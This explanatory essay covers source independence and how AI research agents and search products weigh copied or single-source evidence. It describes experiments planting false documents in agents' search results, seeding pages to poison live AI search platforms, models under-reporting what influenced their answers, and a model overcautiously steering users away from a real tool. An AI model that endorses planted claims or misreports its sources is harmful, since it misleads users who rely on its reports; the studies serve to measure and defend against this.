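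Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) mentions a man who doubts a newspaper report and buys more copies of the same edition to check it. Lackey's objection does not apply to him, because no editor or reporter made a new decision when he bought another copy, and he could have predicted every word of it. The extra copies would help only if he feared that his own had a printing fault. Sources are therefore independent only with respect to a particular kind of error. Two copies of a newspaper can have unrelated smudges and the same false story. Similarly, two articles about the insoles can rely on one trial for the 30 percent figure and on separate interviews for what the insoles cost.

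Sources can also depend on each other without any copying. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge the sex of chickens by the same method, which is right 90 percent of the time and never misapplied. They may have discovered the method separately, and all of them are perfectly rational, but their unanimous verdict is no stronger evidence than one person's. The 51 follow-up studies of lung surgery came close to this, since in all of them the effect of carefully selecting patients could look like a benefit of the operation.

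Even the most reliable source available may add no evidence for a reader who already has the sources it draws on. If three friends answer a question independently and each is right five times in six, a fourth person who adopts the majority answer will be right 93 percent of the time. But anyone who already knows the three answers learns nothing from the fourth. Similarly, a review article that only tallies published studies may be the best single document on its subject, but a reader who cites both the review and all the studies in it counts the studies twice.

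Dependence between sources can occasionally make their agreement more valuable. If two people have complementary strengths and rarely make the same mistake, their agreement is worth more than that of two independent people with the same accuracy. Confirmation from a company's rival may be stronger evidence for this reason, at least when the rival would have preferred to find the opposite.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that it is reasonable to assume that sources are independent unless there is evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in one field are so often influenced by the same third person or group. Not assuming independence looks safer for web pages that repeat one distinctive figure.

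### Signs of copying

Readers can sometimes tell from the sources themselves that one copied from another. Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of this than shared truths. Two careful writers working separately will both give the correct year of a trial, but they are unlikely to give the same wrong year.

*Integrating conflicting data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method based on this idea for combining conflicting databases. The following example applies the same reasoning to invented numbers. Two websites each list ten facts, and each site gets 20 percent of them wrong. Every fact has ten possible wrong values, all equally likely. If one site copies, it takes 80 percent of its entries from the other and researches the rest itself.

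| For one fact, the sites give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same correct value | 0.64 | 0.768 | × 1.2 |
| the same wrong value | 0.004 | 0.161 | × 40 |
| different values | 0.356 | 0.071 | ÷ 5 |

The independent sites are both wrong about a fact 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and in one-tenth of those cases they give the same wrong value, so they agree on a wrong value 0.4 percent of the time. If one site copies from the other, it repeats most of the other's mistakes, so the probability that they agree on a wrong value is 40 times as high, or 16 percent.

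Suppose the initial chance that one site copied from the other is 1 percent. If they agree on ten correct facts, the chance rises to only 6 percent. If they agree on eight correct facts and two wrong ones, it rises to almost 99 percent. For the same reason, a copied misquotation is revealing in studies of whether researchers have read the papers they cite.

The result depends heavily on how many wrong values are plausible. If each fact has only one popular misconception, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 4 instead of 40. A shared mistake also cannot show which site copied the other, or whether both copied a third. This hardly matters for counting origins, because in each case the two sites should not count as two origins.

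A source can also copy without leaving any sign. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) prove that text alone can't identify shared origins with certainty if two possible histories with different origins would produce the same text. For example, two reporters might each phone the insole company and receive the same answer, or one might copy the other's article. If the articles would read the same either way, no one can tell from their wording which happened.

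### How people judge a shared source

Many people fail to discount a shared source even when they notice it. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five online experiments, each with 240 adults. In the first, two groups read four articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving and one predicting that it would not. The four optimistic articles cited four different experts for one group and the same expert for the other. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the economy would improve.

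People who had read about four experts were 15 points more confident than the group that read one article on each side, and people who had read about one expert four times were 13 points more confident than that group. The difference between the four-expert and one-expert groups was not statistically significant. Participants were good at recognising which experts the articles had cited, so inattention does not explain the result.

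One possible defence of these participants resembles Lackey's objection to Goldman. If four journalists choose to quote the same expert, that expert may be especially good. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the news articles with student essays about a Swedish tax policy, since students have no special ability to vet an economist. They also gave every essay on the favourable side the same six facts, so that reading more essays supplied no new arguments. The pattern was the same, with gains of 12 points for several sources and 11 for one. Students may still pick the most persuasive source they can find, so a weaker version of the defence remains possible.

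Another experiment asked participants which kind of agreement is more believable. Half chose agreement between articles with different sources, a third said both kinds were equally believable, and 16 percent chose agreement between articles that shared one source. Even those who favored different sources did not clearly act on that view. Their confidence rose by 20 points with several sources and by 14 points with one, but the difference was not significant. With only about 40 such people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a tendency to give single-source agreement somewhat less weight.

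People were much better at discounting repetition when the question was whether a bear had appeared at a school. Several witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, but several articles about one witness raised it by only 4. Repeating a report of a bear adds no second sighting, while someone who repeats an economic forecast might have thought about it first. Readers seem able to discount copies when it is obvious what an independent observation would be. The insole pages are more like the economic forecast, because a reader would have to know that the number of trials is what matters.

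### Language models and repeated text

Language models show a similar weakness, and experiments on them can separate the effect of another source from the effect of repeated words. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They gave each model two tables of facts about a fictional person, place or product. The tables disagreed on one point, and the model had to choose the correct value. The researchers measured how much the model's probabilities changed when they added the names of invented sources.

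The models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both of these to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Repetition could reverse this order. The researchers set a government source against social media accounts in three ways, with these average changes in preference compared with one source on each side:

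| What the model saw on the social media side | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| One table credited to two accounts | 6 points |
| The same table twice, credited to two accounts | 34 points |
| The same table twice, credited to one account | 30 points |

Naming a second account made little difference unless the researchers also printed the table again. Printing it again made a large difference even when both copies named the same account, although a second copy from the same account should add no evidence. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text. It is less clear how they should have responded to two accounts, because nothing in the test showed whether the accounts were independent.

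Telling models that repetition should not influence their choice reduced the problem, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) worked better. Schuster and colleagues recorded a model's answers without repetition, then trained a copy of the model to give the same answers when one of the tables appeared twice. In a contest between government sources and unnamed ones, this training combined with an instruction to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government source.

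The result covers one small model, Gemma-3-4B, and exact duplicates, which ordinary software could have removed before the model received them. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that duplicates are much harder to remove from real documents. All 13 models also had to choose an answer without any written reasoning.

How a search tool divides up a page may also matter. Liu, Zhou and Wang gave four small open models the same 160 words from one document, in the same order, as either one record or four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points. If a search tool returns several excerpts from one long page and only one from each of the others, the long page could gain influence just because it was split.

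Repetition had a weaker effect in work by Ross and colleagues, as described by Liu, Zhou and Wang. Duplicates and paraphrases did little to improve models' accuracy on fictional questions, while more varied documents improved it a great deal. However, the documents in that work were not meant to mislead. Repeating a false statement may still make a model more likely to accept it, even if repeating a true one does little for accuracy.

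*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested how repetition affects models' acceptance of false claims about invented people. Two small models, phi4 and Llama 3.2, accepted far more of the claims when the number of reports and outlets rose from one to three. Adding a note that the copies shared one source made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, did take such notes into account. Without a note, it accepted the claims 76 percent of the time after three identical reports and 100 percent of the time after three reports in different words. It may have treated identical wording as a warning sign, but newswires and bloggers routinely reword reports.

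### Models that know where reports came from

The best recent models can almost perfectly discount correlated reports if told how the reports are related. Shao and colleagues gave six models 2,976 puzzles about a hidden yes-or-no fact. In each puzzle, two sources issued three reports each, and reports from the same source had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. The prompt stated which reports shared a source, how reliable they were and how strongly they depended on each other, so every puzzle had a correct probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two puzzles.

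The other models did worse. Three reports that were certain to be the same should have counted as one, but Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.9. Qwen2.5-32B counted them as 3.4 and Gemma-3-27B as 5.5, both more than three independent reports should count for. GPT-6 Luna instead often repeated the probability it had started with.

Reasoning may explain part of the gap. Opus and Sol had their reasoning modes on, at a low setting, and the other four models did not. Haiku could still write out some working before its answer. When told to leave this out on 998 of the puzzles, it gave 75 nearly exact answers instead of 375, although the researchers ran that test later and call it exploratory. The models in *Whose Facts Win?* had no chance to reason, so those results may exaggerate how strongly current research assistants respond to repetition.

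Shao and colleagues found that telling a model to count each source once can help or harm, depending on whether the reports are pure copies. When they were, the instruction cut Haiku's typical error (the root mean square) from about 18 percentage points to 3. When the reports came from the same source but had unrelated errors, it raised Haiku's typical error from 12 points to 21. Opus and Sol went from almost no error to 21 points in that case, because they followed the instruction and ignored good evidence.

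A research assistant could easily make the same mistake by treating three trials from one laboratory as copies of one trial, even though each studied a different group of patients and they share perhaps only some habits. A softer instruction told the models that copies and paraphrases add nothing, while separate reports from one source may add something. It did almost no harm to any of the four commercial models tested, though it helped Haiku much less with pure copies.

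In ordinary use, nobody gives the assistant a correlation. When the researchers described the dependence only in words, such as its rank among four levels, Opus and Sol adjusted their answers in the right direction, but Opus came within 0.001 of the exact value in only 319 of 998 puzzles and Sol in only 435. The researchers still told the models which reports shared a source. An assistant reading five pages about insoles must work that out from them, and none of these tests required a model to do so or to find its own documents.

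A model's training data is another source of unknown origin. Kawada and Kellis (2026) found in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that models adopt a source's error more often when the error matches an answer that was already plausible to the model. If the training data included copies of a press release, a model could treat its memory of the claim as confirmation of the page it has just retrieved.

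Recognising a shared origin may not be enough either. Shao and colleagues cite two studies from October 2026, one by Krishna and colleagues and one by Zhang, Jiang and Lu, which found that models can recognise that sources share an origin without using this in their judgements. Krishna and colleagues studied medical claims and found that models gave too much credit to several papers about the same trial.

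## How far one document can move an AI report

Citations are a poor guide to what shaped a report, so the direct way to test for single-source dependence is to remove a source, rerun the system and see whether the claim disappears.

### The removal test

One rerun is not enough because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) therefore use four. They first give a model a short question and information that points to one answer, such as a user's suggestion. If the model gives that answer, they collect four new answers without the information. They count the information as influential if the suggested answer comes up at most once in the four. If it comes up three or four times, the model would probably have given it anyway. They leave out cases where it comes up twice.

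Removing a page takes away its text and also changes a research agent's search results, which may change the agent's next query and when it stops searching. All of these changes are part of the page's effect. As with the insole stories, the tester also has to remove every page with the same origin.

Researchers can run the comparison in the other direction by adding a document with a claim that appears nowhere else. If the claim appears in half of the reports written with the document and in none written without it, then that half depends on the document. Researchers can also make the claim false, so that nobody can argue the system was right to accept it.

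### One false document among real ones

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, did this with 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a test set for deep research agents. They prepared a specific false conclusion for each task and had a language model write documents supporting it. One task asked how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The false conclusion was that a new keyword in the chemistry program Gaussian solved the problem, improved accuracy by at least 17.3 percent and was already used by 92 percent of research groups in the field. The keyword does not exist. The researchers checked all 100 false conclusions by hand against primary sources, official records or peer-reviewed papers.

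The researchers added the documents to the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, without putting any of them online. Each agent ran with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro in turn. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed it, not if it merely mentioned or refuted it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro graded the reports and agreed with human graders on 99.7 percent of a sample of 300.

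Without a false document, no report reached the false conclusion. With one, an average of 54.7 percent did. A second raised the average to 59.5 percent, and it stayed near 60 percent with three, four or five. The problem is that one false document was enough to mislead more than half of the reports. It is reasonable that the extra documents had little effect, since they all repeated the same invention and added no evidence.

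The researchers also tested Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product. They could not alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as local files and left its web search on. Gemini adopted the false conclusion more often when given additional copies, in 27 percent of reports with one document and 54 percent with three. These figures are not fully comparable with those for the open agents, because it may be reasonable for a system to give more weight to a user's file than to a web page.

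Most of the other tests allowed up to three false documents per task, normally in the form of research papers from prestigious-sounding institutions. The researchers then varied the apparent publisher or the style:

| False documents | Six open combinations, average adoption | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, high-authority publisher | 61.0% | 54% |
| Papers, medium-authority publisher | 57.7% | 46% |
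| Papers, low-authority publisher | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blogs, high-authority publisher | 53.0% | 41% |
| News articles, high-authority publisher | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media posts, high-authority publisher | 37.5% | 28% |

The instructions for writing the documents required equal quality at every level of authority, so differences in results between publishers should come mainly from their names and web addresses. These strongly affected Gemini. They affected the open agents much less, and those agents still accepted nearly half of the false conclusions from obscure publishers. Style affected the open agents more than the publisher did. Preferring research papers is sensible because they are usually better evidence than social media posts, but anyone with a language model can now produce something that looks like a paper.

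Timing had the largest effect. When the documents appeared in the agent's first search, 40.5 percent of reports adopted the false conclusion. When they could appear only in later searches, 44.2 percent did. When they appeared at the end of the last set of results, with no searches left before the agent wrote its report, 85.5 percent did. WebThinker adopted the false conclusion in 27.7 percent of reports when the documents appeared early, compared with 53.3 percent for DeerFlow, but lost this advantage when they appeared last. An agent that finds a false claim early can still find better information in a later search.

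The documents' position in the list of results hardly mattered. Adoption was 66.2 percent when they came first and 64.5 percent when they came last.

Similar overall adoption rates could also result from different weaknesses. WebThinker with Intern-S1-Pro retrieved a false document in 72 of the 100 tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76 percent of those, or 55 percent of all tasks. With Qwen3.5-397B, it retrieved a false document in 98 tasks but adopted the conclusion in only 51 percent of those, or 50 percent of all tasks. Intern-S1-Pro would probably have adopted the false conclusion more often if it had been better at searching.

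### Why agents accept what the same models reject

Before the agents saw any of these documents, five models with web search, including all three that later ran the open agents, had judged every one of them false. A model could therefore reject a document when asked about it and then, as part of an agent, endorse its conclusion in a report.

The five models' verdict was unanimous partly because the researchers filtered the documents. If any model accepted a document, the researchers had it rewritten and checked again, and they kept only those that all five rejected. The result therefore does not measure how often these models would catch a false page on the open web. But each model was able to reject every document that remained, so a lack of ability does not easily explain the later reports.

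A checker searches for evidence about a document because it has to decide whether the document is true. An agent is trying to answer a user's question, so a document that answers it in one clear sentence looks like progress.

*DRNOISE* (2026) supports this explanation with a test in which the correct answer could always be worked out from the records provided. In one of its 100 tasks, the model must find the supplier that held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record identifies the supplier, but two separate chains of directories, certificates and delivery logs lead to the same one. The researchers ran every task twice, once with only its original records and once with one added summary that gave a wrong answer. Four models that did well without the summary did far worse with it. GPT-5.4 fell from 82 to 16 percent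 correct, Gemini 3.5 Flash from 96 to 26, MiMo v2.5 from 82 to 1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 89 to 1.

GPT-5.4 could weigh the evidence well. When the researchers gave it all the records along with the false summary, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. When it had to search for the records itself, the summary seems to have led it to stop early. It averaged 4.5 searches per task, down from 7.1, and retrieved a complete chain of records in 16 tasks, down from 45.

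Stopping early does not explain every failure. In the run the researchers analysed most closely, GPT-5.4 switched from the right answer to the false one on 68 tasks. In 10 of these, it had retrieved a complete chain of the records it needed but still repeated the summary.

Agents also don't necessarily search more when sources conflict. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four fictional webs with 15,476 articles in total and placed one false article at the top of each agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, although true articles were available and it could search almost without limit. It used its tools 6.6 times per question with the false article and 6.5 times without it, and its stated confidence remained high. People with the same search tool scored 98 percent without the false article and 93 percent with it. The human results came from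 a small sample from one of the four webs, but they show that ordinary checking could solve the problem. The six models tested were all from OpenAI, and newer ones have replaced them.

### Defences

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. One was an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified and to check every claim that affects the conclusion. The other was a second agent, running on the same model, which searched for evidence on each important claim in the finished report and corrected or removed the weak ones. Adoption of the false conclusion, across the three models, fell within these ranges:

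- no defence: 60 to 76 percent
- instruction only: 37 to 57 percent
- second agent only: 20 to 58 percent
- both: 15 to 62 percent

Combining the instruction with the second agent worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For Intern-S1-Pro, adoption was 62 percent with both, compared with 57 percent with the instruction alone and 58 percent with the second agent alone. That gap of four or five reports in a hundred could be chance, but adding the second agent to the instruction clearly didn't help. The researchers note that the second agent searched the same mixture of real and false documents, so it could find a false one again and take it as support.

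The instruction's wording may also have limited its effect. It allowed the agent to rely on a claim supported by "a primary or directly relevant source", or by independent reliable ones. A fake research paper looks like a primary source, so an agent could follow the instruction exactly and still accept the Gaussian keyword.

More specific instructions can work better, at least when the person writing them knows what the false document will look like. In *DRNOISE*, when the false summary was present, a general request to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two instructions that told it to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised the score to 67 and 64. The researchers treat these two instructions as tests of what the model can do, since a real user would not know that the false document was a summary.

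### Would this happen in ordinary use?

Each document in these experiments stated a complete answer to the exact question the agent was working on, while a false page on the real web will usually be about something slightly different. The 54.7 percent is therefore the risk once a false document that closely matches the question is in the search results, not an estimate of how many AI reports are wrong.

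Some of the false conclusions also concerned things that do not exist. Web pages rarely deny the existence of something nobody has heard of, so an agent that searched for criticism of the Gaussian keyword would find none. In their own checking, Zhu and colleagues therefore did not count a failed web search as proof. They accepted that something did not exist only if a record that should be complete left it out. For the keyword, that record might be the program's own list of keywords.

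The experiments with contradicting evidence show that one document can sway a report even when other sources disagree with it. But they favoured the false document because it stated its answer directly, while the true answer had to be pieced together from several pages. When *DRNOISE* replaced one chain of records with a true report that stated the answer directly, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63. On many real subjects, at least one good page states the truth plainly, so agents should do better there than in most of these tests.

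Studies of product recommendations come closer to everyday use. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, gave models ten real search results in which a fake product had replaced a real one on some pages. With one such page at the top of the list, open-weight models recommended the fake product for 2 to 27 percent of queries. With that page lower down, the average was 1 to 4 percent. This conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' finding that position hardly matters. The difference may arise because the other nine pages named real products the model could recommend instead, whereas nothing else in an agent's results offered the same invented answer. Zhu and colleagues also used up to three false documents in their test of position.

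Models were more easily misled on subjects they had little prior knowledge of. With three altered pages at the top, the 12 models in Luo and Chen's main test recommended a fake option for 82 percent of dining queries but 23 percent of queries about phones and computers. People often use research assistants for subjects they know little about, and the models will also have little prior knowledge of some of those subjects.

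*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that some models can resist false recommendations. The researchers tested 13 models on questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the false recommendation, while GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8 percent of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4 percent. Endorsement rose with the number of different sources that seemed to agree, but not when one source appeared repeatedly, so the models were not simply responding to repeated text. However, the researchers supplied all of the agreeing sources, so models that responded to their number were still counting sources that shared an origin.

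A model's resistance to false pages in one study poorly predicts its resistance in another. Gemini 3 Flash was the most easily misled of the 13 models in that test but the least easily misled of the 12 in Luo and Chen's, at 13 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 0 percent in the first study and 50 percent in Luo and Chen's. The two studies differed in subject, language and the form of the false pages, and the results do not show which of these differences mattered.

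Caution can also make an assistant less useful. In a small side test with no false content, Claude Sonnet 4.6 steered users away from a real software tool in 8 of 10 cases. An assistant that rejected every unfamiliar claim would do well in all of these experiments but would rarely help users learn anything new.

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest models of any of these search tests. Ten models searched a collection of about 72,000 real pages, plus roughly five false pages for each of 154 invented brands. Depending on how convincing the false pages were, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed an invented brand in 30 to 52 percent of the cases where it saw one. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 33 to 48 percent and Kimi K3 in 32 to 38 percent. A prompt urging caution lowered the range to 11 to 24 percent for Kimi K3 and 17 to 33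 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, but barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's results. It also made all ten models' answers somewhat less useful.

Since each brand had several pages behind it, these results measure dependence on one origin, not one document. They still suggest the weakness had not disappeared by September 2026. None of these studies tested Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, which did very well on Shao and colleagues' puzzles when told how the reports were related.

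### Tests on live search products

Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested ten AI search platforms in public use, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and DeepSeek. They invented a concept, published pages about it and then questioned the platforms. Within seven days, eight of the ten had cited the pages. When the team repeated the test with ten other invented topics, nine were cited or left a trace in at least one platform's answers.

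An AI platform can cite a page without accepting its claims. The researchers put distinctive details into their pages and checked whether the answers repeated them. Once a platform started citing pages about the invented concept, on average 63 percent of its answers cited one and 32 percent repeated a distinctive detail. For an invented product, the figures were 36 and 5 percent.

The effect was also much weaker on a subject that was already widely discussed. Only three of the ten platforms cited the researchers' pages on it, and about 4 percent of those three platforms' later answers contained a planted detail. Competition from other pages may not be the whole reason, since the subjects differed in several ways, but the result is what we would expect if a single page has the most influence when nobody else has written about the subject. A search system can then do little except cite the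 page, label it as the only source, or decline to answer.

The researchers deleted the pages after 11 days, but some platforms went on citing them over the next four days, possibly because they had kept stored copies. A publisher who withdraws a mistaken page therefore cannot assume that AI answers will drop the claim the same day.

Liu and colleagues also asked each platform 120 ordinary questions and recorded 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited web domains made up 20.5 percent of citations on DeepSeek and 70.8 percent on Baidu's Wenxin, with the other platforms in between. Some platforms cited their owners' sites disproportionately. Baidu's domains made up 24.4 percent of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times their share on the other platforms. The most-cited domains mostly differed between platforms, so two platforms would often draw on different parts of the web.

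Heavy use of a few domains differs from single-source dependence. YouTube and Wikipedia each contain material from a vast number of origins, while twenty small news sites may all carry the same press release. Concentration still matters because a few site owners' rules about who may publish affect a large share of what AI search users see. Liu and colleagues suggest limiting how much any one domain can contribute, but warn that this could worsen answers to narrow questions that call for a specialised source.

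### When one source is enough

Many good answers would fail the removal test. The best source for a country's population in a given year is usually the census. Almanacs and encyclopaedias mostly copy from it, so citing five of them would make the answer look better supported without improving it. Likewise, the natural source for the wording of a law is the law itself, and for the price of a product, the seller's page.

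One highly reliable source can raise a reader's confidence as much as several less reliable ones. In the earlier example, three independent sources raised confidence in a claim from 10 to 88 percent. Suppose instead that a single source would make the claim 95 percent of the time if it was true and 1 percent of the time if it was false. That source alone would multiply the odds by 95, raising the reader's confidence from 10 to 91 percent.

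A report on the lung operation for colorectal cancer would depend on a single source if it relied mainly on the randomised trial. It would still be better than a report that counted the 51 follow-up studies, which share a flaw.

Relying on one source is justified if the source was in a position to know and if better or independent evidence does not exist or would add little. It also depends on which claim the source is used to support. The insole company's press release is excellent evidence that the company claims a 30 percent reduction in falls, but weak evidence that the insoles cause such a reduction.

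The report should then describe the evidence for the claim. For the insoles, it could say that one trial by the manufacturer, with 48 residents and no comparison group, found 30 percent fewer falls, and that the other articles the assistant found repeat this result. It should also say whether the assistant looked for other trials. The best agents in *TaxoBench* found a quarter or less of the papers that experts had cited, so the only trial an assistant finds may not be the only one that exists. For a census figure, the name of the census and the year are usually enough.

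Assistants are unlikely to disclose this reliably on their own. Zhou and colleagues asked 11 leading models to end each answer with a line naming any information it depended on. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models acknowledged it in 1 to 31 percent of cases. GPT-5 mini acknowledged it in 71 percent, but also credited the suggestion in 65 percent of the cases where it had not changed the answer. The questions were short and the suggestions came from users, so the rates could be quite different for a long report based on web pages.

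Training can help. Zhou and colleagues ran the removal test on a model's own answers, rewrote each answer's final line to match the result, and trained the model on the corrected answers. For one small model, Qwen3-8B, the average of its accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions rose from 49 to 86 percent, where guessing would give 50.

Developers could also run the removal test on the report itself, but the system would have to write many more reports. A report that draws on five origins would need 20 more, assuming four reruns without each origin. That might be worthwhile for a medical guideline, but hardly for a decision about whether to buy insoles.

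## How source diversity is measured and what audits find

The removal test takes a lot of work to run, so most audits of AI search count citations instead. They measure source diversity, which is how many different sources an assistant cites and how evenly it spreads its citations among them. An auditor can do this for thousands of answers with little work, usually by treating each web domain, such as nytimes.com, as one source.

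### One report, counted two ways

Suppose an assistant writes a report on the sensor insoles, with 20 citations for the claim that they prevent falls. Eight citations go to a newspaper's site, four to a trade magazine's and one each to eight other sites. Eighteen trace back to the company's press release, and the other two to a hospital's trial and a care home's records. The report therefore cites ten domains but draws on only three original sources.

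The table shows five common measures applied to both counts. In the formulas, *p* is the share of citations that go to one domain or origin.

| Measure | Formula | Ten domains | Three origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-two share | sum of the two largest *p* | 60% | 95% |
| Gini index | average difference between two citation counts ÷ (2 × average count) | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | sum of all *p*² | 0.22 | 0.82 |
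| Effective number of sources | 1 ÷ sum of all *p*² | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Entropy | −(sum of all *p* × ln *p*) | 1.89 | 0.39 |

For the domains, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 0.4² + 0.2² + (8 × 0.05²) = 0.22. This is the chance that two random draws from the list of citations give the same domain. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of sources, which is the number of equally cited sources that would be just as concentrated. For the ten domains, it is about 4.5. For the origins, the index is 0.9² + (2 × 0.05²) = 0.815, so the effective number is about 1.2.

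Both columns use the same formulas, but the second requires someone to trace every page to its origin. Counting domains therefore cannot establish that sources are independent. It can also understate the evidence, since eight citations to a national statistics office might draw on eight separate surveys.

Each measure also leaves out some information. A top-*k* share, the share of citations that go to the *k* most-cited sources, does not reflect how the rest are distributed. In the example, the top-two share would be 60 percent whether the last eight citations went to eight sites or were split equally between two. The Fudan team's figures for the 20 most-cited domains on each platform are top-*k* shares.

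The Gini index is 0 when all sources get equal numbers of citations and approaches 1 when a few get nearly all of them. It ignores how many sources there are, so an assistant that cites two sites ten times each scores 0, as does one that cites ten sites twice each. If the first assistant also cites ten new sites once each, its Gini index rises to 0.5, which looks like a loss of diversity, although its effective number of sources rises from 2 to 4.3.

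The Herfindahl-Hirschman index gives little weight to rarely cited sources. The single citation to the hospital's trial contributes 0.0025 to an index of 0.22, although the trial may be the best evidence in the report. Entropy gives rare sources more weight, but its values are harder to interpret. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy produces another effective number, which is 6.6 for the domains and 1.5 for the origins. Effective numbers from two audits are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula.

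Jaccard overlap compares two lists of sources by dividing the number of sources on both lists by the number on either list. If two assistants cite ten pages each and have two in common, the overlap is 2/18, or 0.11. Lists of unequal length limit the score. If one assistant cites five pages and another cites the same five plus ten more, the overlap is only 0.33. A bigger problem is that the measure counts copies of the same material as different sources. In the insole example, one assistant could cite the newswire and the newspaper while another cites the trade magazine and the blog. Their overlap would be zero, although both rely on one press release.

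### Within an answer and across answers

Auditors often pool citations from thousands of answers, which can hide how few sources each reader sees. If an assistant answers 20 questions with one source each, always from a different site, its pooled effective number of sources is 20, even though each reader sees only one. An assistant that cites the same ten sites equally in every answer has a pooled effective number of 10, but each reader sees ten sources.

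An AI search product can cite few domains per prompt and still cite a diverse set across many prompts. In a small audit, *Scoring With the Engine*, Tannenbaum (2026) recorded the citations that four AI search products gave for 15 commercial prompts on one day in June 2026. Microsoft Copilot cited an average of 4.2 domains per prompt, and its pooled citations had an effective number of 43.6 domains. Google cited an average of 10.3 domains per prompt, but its pooled number was slightly lower, at 42.5.

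### Wider or narrower than ordinary search?

Two large audits appear to disagree about whether AI search widens the range of sites people see. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran about 12,000 queries in 2024 and repeated them in 2025, simulating searches from up to 243 countries. They compared the sites in Google's AI Overviews with those on the first page of ordinary results. AI Overviews linked more often to the 1,000 most popular sites and less often to little-visited ones. With 2.8 million sets of results, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant, so significance is a poor measure of the effect's size.

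They also found less variety in what the AI Overviews said. Software converted each sentence or bullet point of an AI Overview into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and did the same for each snippet in the ordinary results. The variety of a result was the average distance between its pieces:

variety = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs

AI Overviews scored lower for variety in every category of question. The gap remained after the researchers had a model paraphrase a quarter of the sample, so a uniform writing style does not explain it. However, the measure compares sentences from one answer with snippets from separate pages. A snippet based on a misreading of the question would raise the variety score as much as one that offered a new fact.

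Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about diversity in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*. They put 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing. The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 for the traditional engines. But when pooled, the AI engines' citations were spread more evenly across domains, with lower Gini indexes, and 37 percent of the domains in the study appeared only in AI answers.

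Even with these results, each reader of an AI answer could still see fewer sources. Having few citations can also lower the Gini index and make citations look more evenly spread, because many domains will appear only once. Only Gemini and Grok had significantly lower Gini indexes than both Google and Bing, and 38 percent of Gemini's answers and 82 percent of Grok's cited no sites. The 37 percent figure also compares six AI engines combined with only two traditional ones, which gives the AI engines more chances to cite a new domain. Nearly half of the AI citations came from Copilot.

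The choice of baseline matters too. ChatGPT was the only one of the six AI engines whose typical cited domain was more popular than Google's. Compared with Bing, the same was true of three: ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode. (These comparisons use median ranks on Tranco, a list of popular sites made for researchers.)

The two audits also had no AI product in common and used different kinds of queries. Zhang and colleagues started from trending topics, so many of their queries concerned entertainment and sport. Aral and colleagues mostly used general questions from older collections.

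But these differences cannot be the whole explanation. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) and *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared AI Overviews with ordinary Google results, and both audits also found that AI Overviews used popular sites slightly less.

| Audit of AI Overviews | Queries and location | Share of sources from the top 1,000 sites |
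|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | 11,372 queries, up to 243 countries | higher than in ordinary results |
| Grossman and colleagues | 11,500 queries, one US city | 36.5%, against 37.8% in ordinary results |
| Kirsten and colleagues | 4,706 queries, United States | 34%, against 38% in ordinary results |

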